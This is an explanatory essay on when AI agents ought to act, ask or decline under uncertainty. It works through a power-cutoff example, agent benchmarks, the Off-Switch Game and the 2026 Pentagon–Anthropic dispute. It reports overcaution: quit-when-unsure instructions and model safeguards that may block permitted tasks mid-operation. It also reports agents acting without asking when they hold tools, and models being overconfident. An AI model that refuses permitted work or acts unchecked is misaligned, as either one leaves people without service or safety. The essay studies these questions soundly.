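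The simplest method is to multiply the chances that each step succeeds. If an agent gives each of ten steps a 95% chance, the product is about 60%. If the true chance is 90% per step and the steps are independent, the correct figure is about 35%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that small errors in confidence build up in this way, and that an early mistake can affect every later decision. That dependence can also make the product too low. If all ten steps rely on one database entry and succeed or fail together, and each has a true chance of 95%, the overall chance is also 95%.

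SAUP combines its scores with a root mean square, which gives more influence to very uncertain steps than an ordinary average does:

overall uncertainty = √(average of (weight × step uncertainty)²)

With equal weights and illustrative scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.53, compared with an average of 0.37. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested adapted versions of SAUP. Learned weights beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 comparisons, and no version beat the best simple method in any comparison. Because these versions were adapted, the results are not a direct test of the original SAUP.

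Those tests measured a step's uncertainty by the probability the model assigned to the action it wrote, with lower probability counted as greater uncertainty. This is a poor measure of uncertainty about whether people are present. If an inspector was unsure whether a property was vacant but the database entry is just "Status: vacant", the model may assign a high probability to the disconnection command, and the uncertainty score will stay low. Weighting later steps differently cannot recover the inspector's doubt, because the record the agent read left it out.

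Tracking uncertainty can also distract an agent from its task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods across five models and five sets of tasks. Average success fell from 28.6% with the least tracking to 27.0% with the most. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the method and tasks. This drop in success is small enough to accept if better tracking prevents serious harm, but the overconfidence suggests that the reported probabilities need correcting before anyone relies on them.

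### Whether agents ask before acting

An agent that notices it is uncertain must still decide how to respond. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up a folder. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one respect, for example whether the agent would move a file to the bin or delete it permanently.

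Models acted less often when the action was made irreversible, with drops of 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Raising the stakes produced drops of 0 to 65 points. These ranges are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on reversibility and stakes also changed something else.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models no longer saw a proposed action, so some may have chosen a milder one that needed no permission. Even so, a model's answer to "Should an agent do this?" is a poor guide to what it will do when it has tools.

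Most of these scenarios involve harmless actions, and the right choice depends mainly on whether the user has given permission. Only 12 were designed around a missing fact. In the power example, the company has given permission, but it is uncertain whether anyone lives in the building. A closer test would use pairs of scenarios with the same instruction but different evidence. In one version, an inspector entered every flat yesterday, while in the other, the building is listed as vacant with no inspection date. Researchers could then count how often agents check before cutting the power.

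Explicit rules may help. Three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% when Pochampally gave them written policies that determined the right decision. The electricity company could forbid disconnection unless someone has checked every flat in the past week. But the agent can apply this rule only if it receives the inspection date and the list of flats, which the database in the example discarded.

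Automatic checks of the command would not catch the problem, because a command to cut the power to an occupied building is valid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested software that examines an agent's commands before they run. The software caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. Althoubi also found that some mistakes raise no error. When agents specified code edits by line number, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of files. An agent that uses an outdated meter number could similarly disconnect the house next door without raising an error.

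### When a person's approval helps

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of asking a human before acting. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good or bad the action would be. The human knows, and allows the action only if it is beneficial.

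In the power example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the building is empty and a 10% chance that someone depends on the electricity. Cutting the power is worth +2 if the building is empty, because it removes the fire hazard, and −10 if someone depends on it. Leaving the power on is worth 0. Cutting it immediately is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10, or 0.8 on average. If a human who knows whether the building is empty decides instead, they cut the power only when it is empty, which is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 on average.

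Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is better if the action could turn out either way. The gain is:

gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance of benefit × average benefit) and (chance of harm × average harm)

Here the two products are 1.8 and 1.0, so waiting gains 1.0. This gain is the value of information, which comes from a person instead of a sensor.

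The result depends on what the human knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human observes the true value of the action and the robot does not. An employee who sees only "Cut power to vacant building?" does not know that value and will approve whether or not the building is vacant. The decision is then still worth 0.8, and waiting only adds a delay.

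Approval can help even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an employee phones the inspector, stops half of the harmful disconnections, and wrongly stops one in ten of the harmless ones. The average value is then 1.8 × 0.9 − 1.0 × 0.5, or 1.12. An employee who decides by tossing a coin lowers it to 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

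They also note that if a robot lacks a key fact, it may choose an action the human knows to be disastrous. In the power example, the employee lacks the key fact, because only the agent received the neighbour's email. Human approval helps only if the employee checks independently, such as by phoning the inspector or visiting the basement, or if the agent forwards the email so that the employee can catch what the agent overlooked.

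### Asking, looking again, limiting or declining

The best default action depends on how likely it is that someone is there and on the downsides of each option. Suppose asking an employee to visit the building causes a delay that lowers the payoff by 0.2, and the employee always finds out whether it is occupied. The agent could instead check the hourly meter readings, which would lower the payoff by 0.1. The readings would correctly flag 70% of occupied buildings and wrongly flag 10% of empty ones. A more reversible step would be to limit the supply to what one small appliance needs, with a payoff of +1 if the building is empty and −1 if it is occupied.

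| Default action (illustrative) | Average value at a 1% chance that someone is there | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | 1.88 | 0.80 | −1.60 |
| Ask someone who visits the building | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Ask someone who sees only "vacant" | 1.68 | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| Check the meter readings | 1.65 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Limit the supply | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

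If the chance that the building is occupied is above 2%, asking someone who visits it is better than cutting the power at once. Below 2%, the delay does more harm than asking is worth. If the wiring has begun to spark and waiting for an answer would do more than 1 unit of harm, the agent should not wait even when the chance is 10%. It could limit the supply immediately and ask in the meantime.

An agent judging whether an action is reversible has to consider the people affected. The company can restore power in seconds, but this will not undo the harm if someone in the basement relied on a ventilator. Limiting the supply is safer only if it leaves enough power for a ventilator.

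An agent that always declines causes no harm itself, but it can give up a larger benefit. Across 100 buildings, each with a 10% chance of being occupied, it would avoid 100 units of harm but lose 180 units of benefit from removing fire hazards. If the agent instead asks about every building, employees who receive hundreds of requests may start approving them without looking.

OpenAI's usage policies tell customers not to use its products to harm people, as Mednick and colleagues report, but this offers little guidance to an agent that doesn't know whether its action would harm anyone. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests instructions that cover such cases. They tell an agent to quit if it does "not have enough knowledge to judge" whether its actions might have negative consequences, but to continue if another action is "definitely safe". In the power example, the agent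 could still check the meter readings, which harms nobody. If the wiring were sparking, the instructions would be too cautious, because quitting would also be dangerous.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about whether models such as Claude, which the military was already using, are reliable enough to attack people without human approval. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

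In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the critical judgement of trained troops. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, said that fully autonomous ones might become critical for defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. He gave no error rates and did not specify how reliable a model would have to be. The experiments on overconfidence lend his argument some support, though they tested programming, not targeting.

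The Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but that the company's limits risked "jeopardizing critical military operations". The department also said it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions. Nolan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" differently. Undersecretary Emil Michael also attacked Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's values, as an attempt to impose corporate laws on Americans.

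Software errors can still go uncaught when a human makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says humans will always decide what to shoot. But Khlaaf calls the line between autonomous weapons and software that advises people "pretty superficial in practice", because people under time pressure tend to approve what the software recommends. Her objection is strongest when the person approving a strike sees only the software's summary. An officer who can listen to the original call, or has fresh video of the building, may catch an error the software missed.

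After Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another law by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

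The court's concern that stopping can do harm applies less to a written exclusion, since planners who know in advance that they cannot use a model for autonomous weapons can choose another system. But Nolan reports that Anthropic had also built safeguards into the models, and these could block a permitted task in the middle of an operation. The danger depends on how often that happens and whether people are ready to take over when it does.
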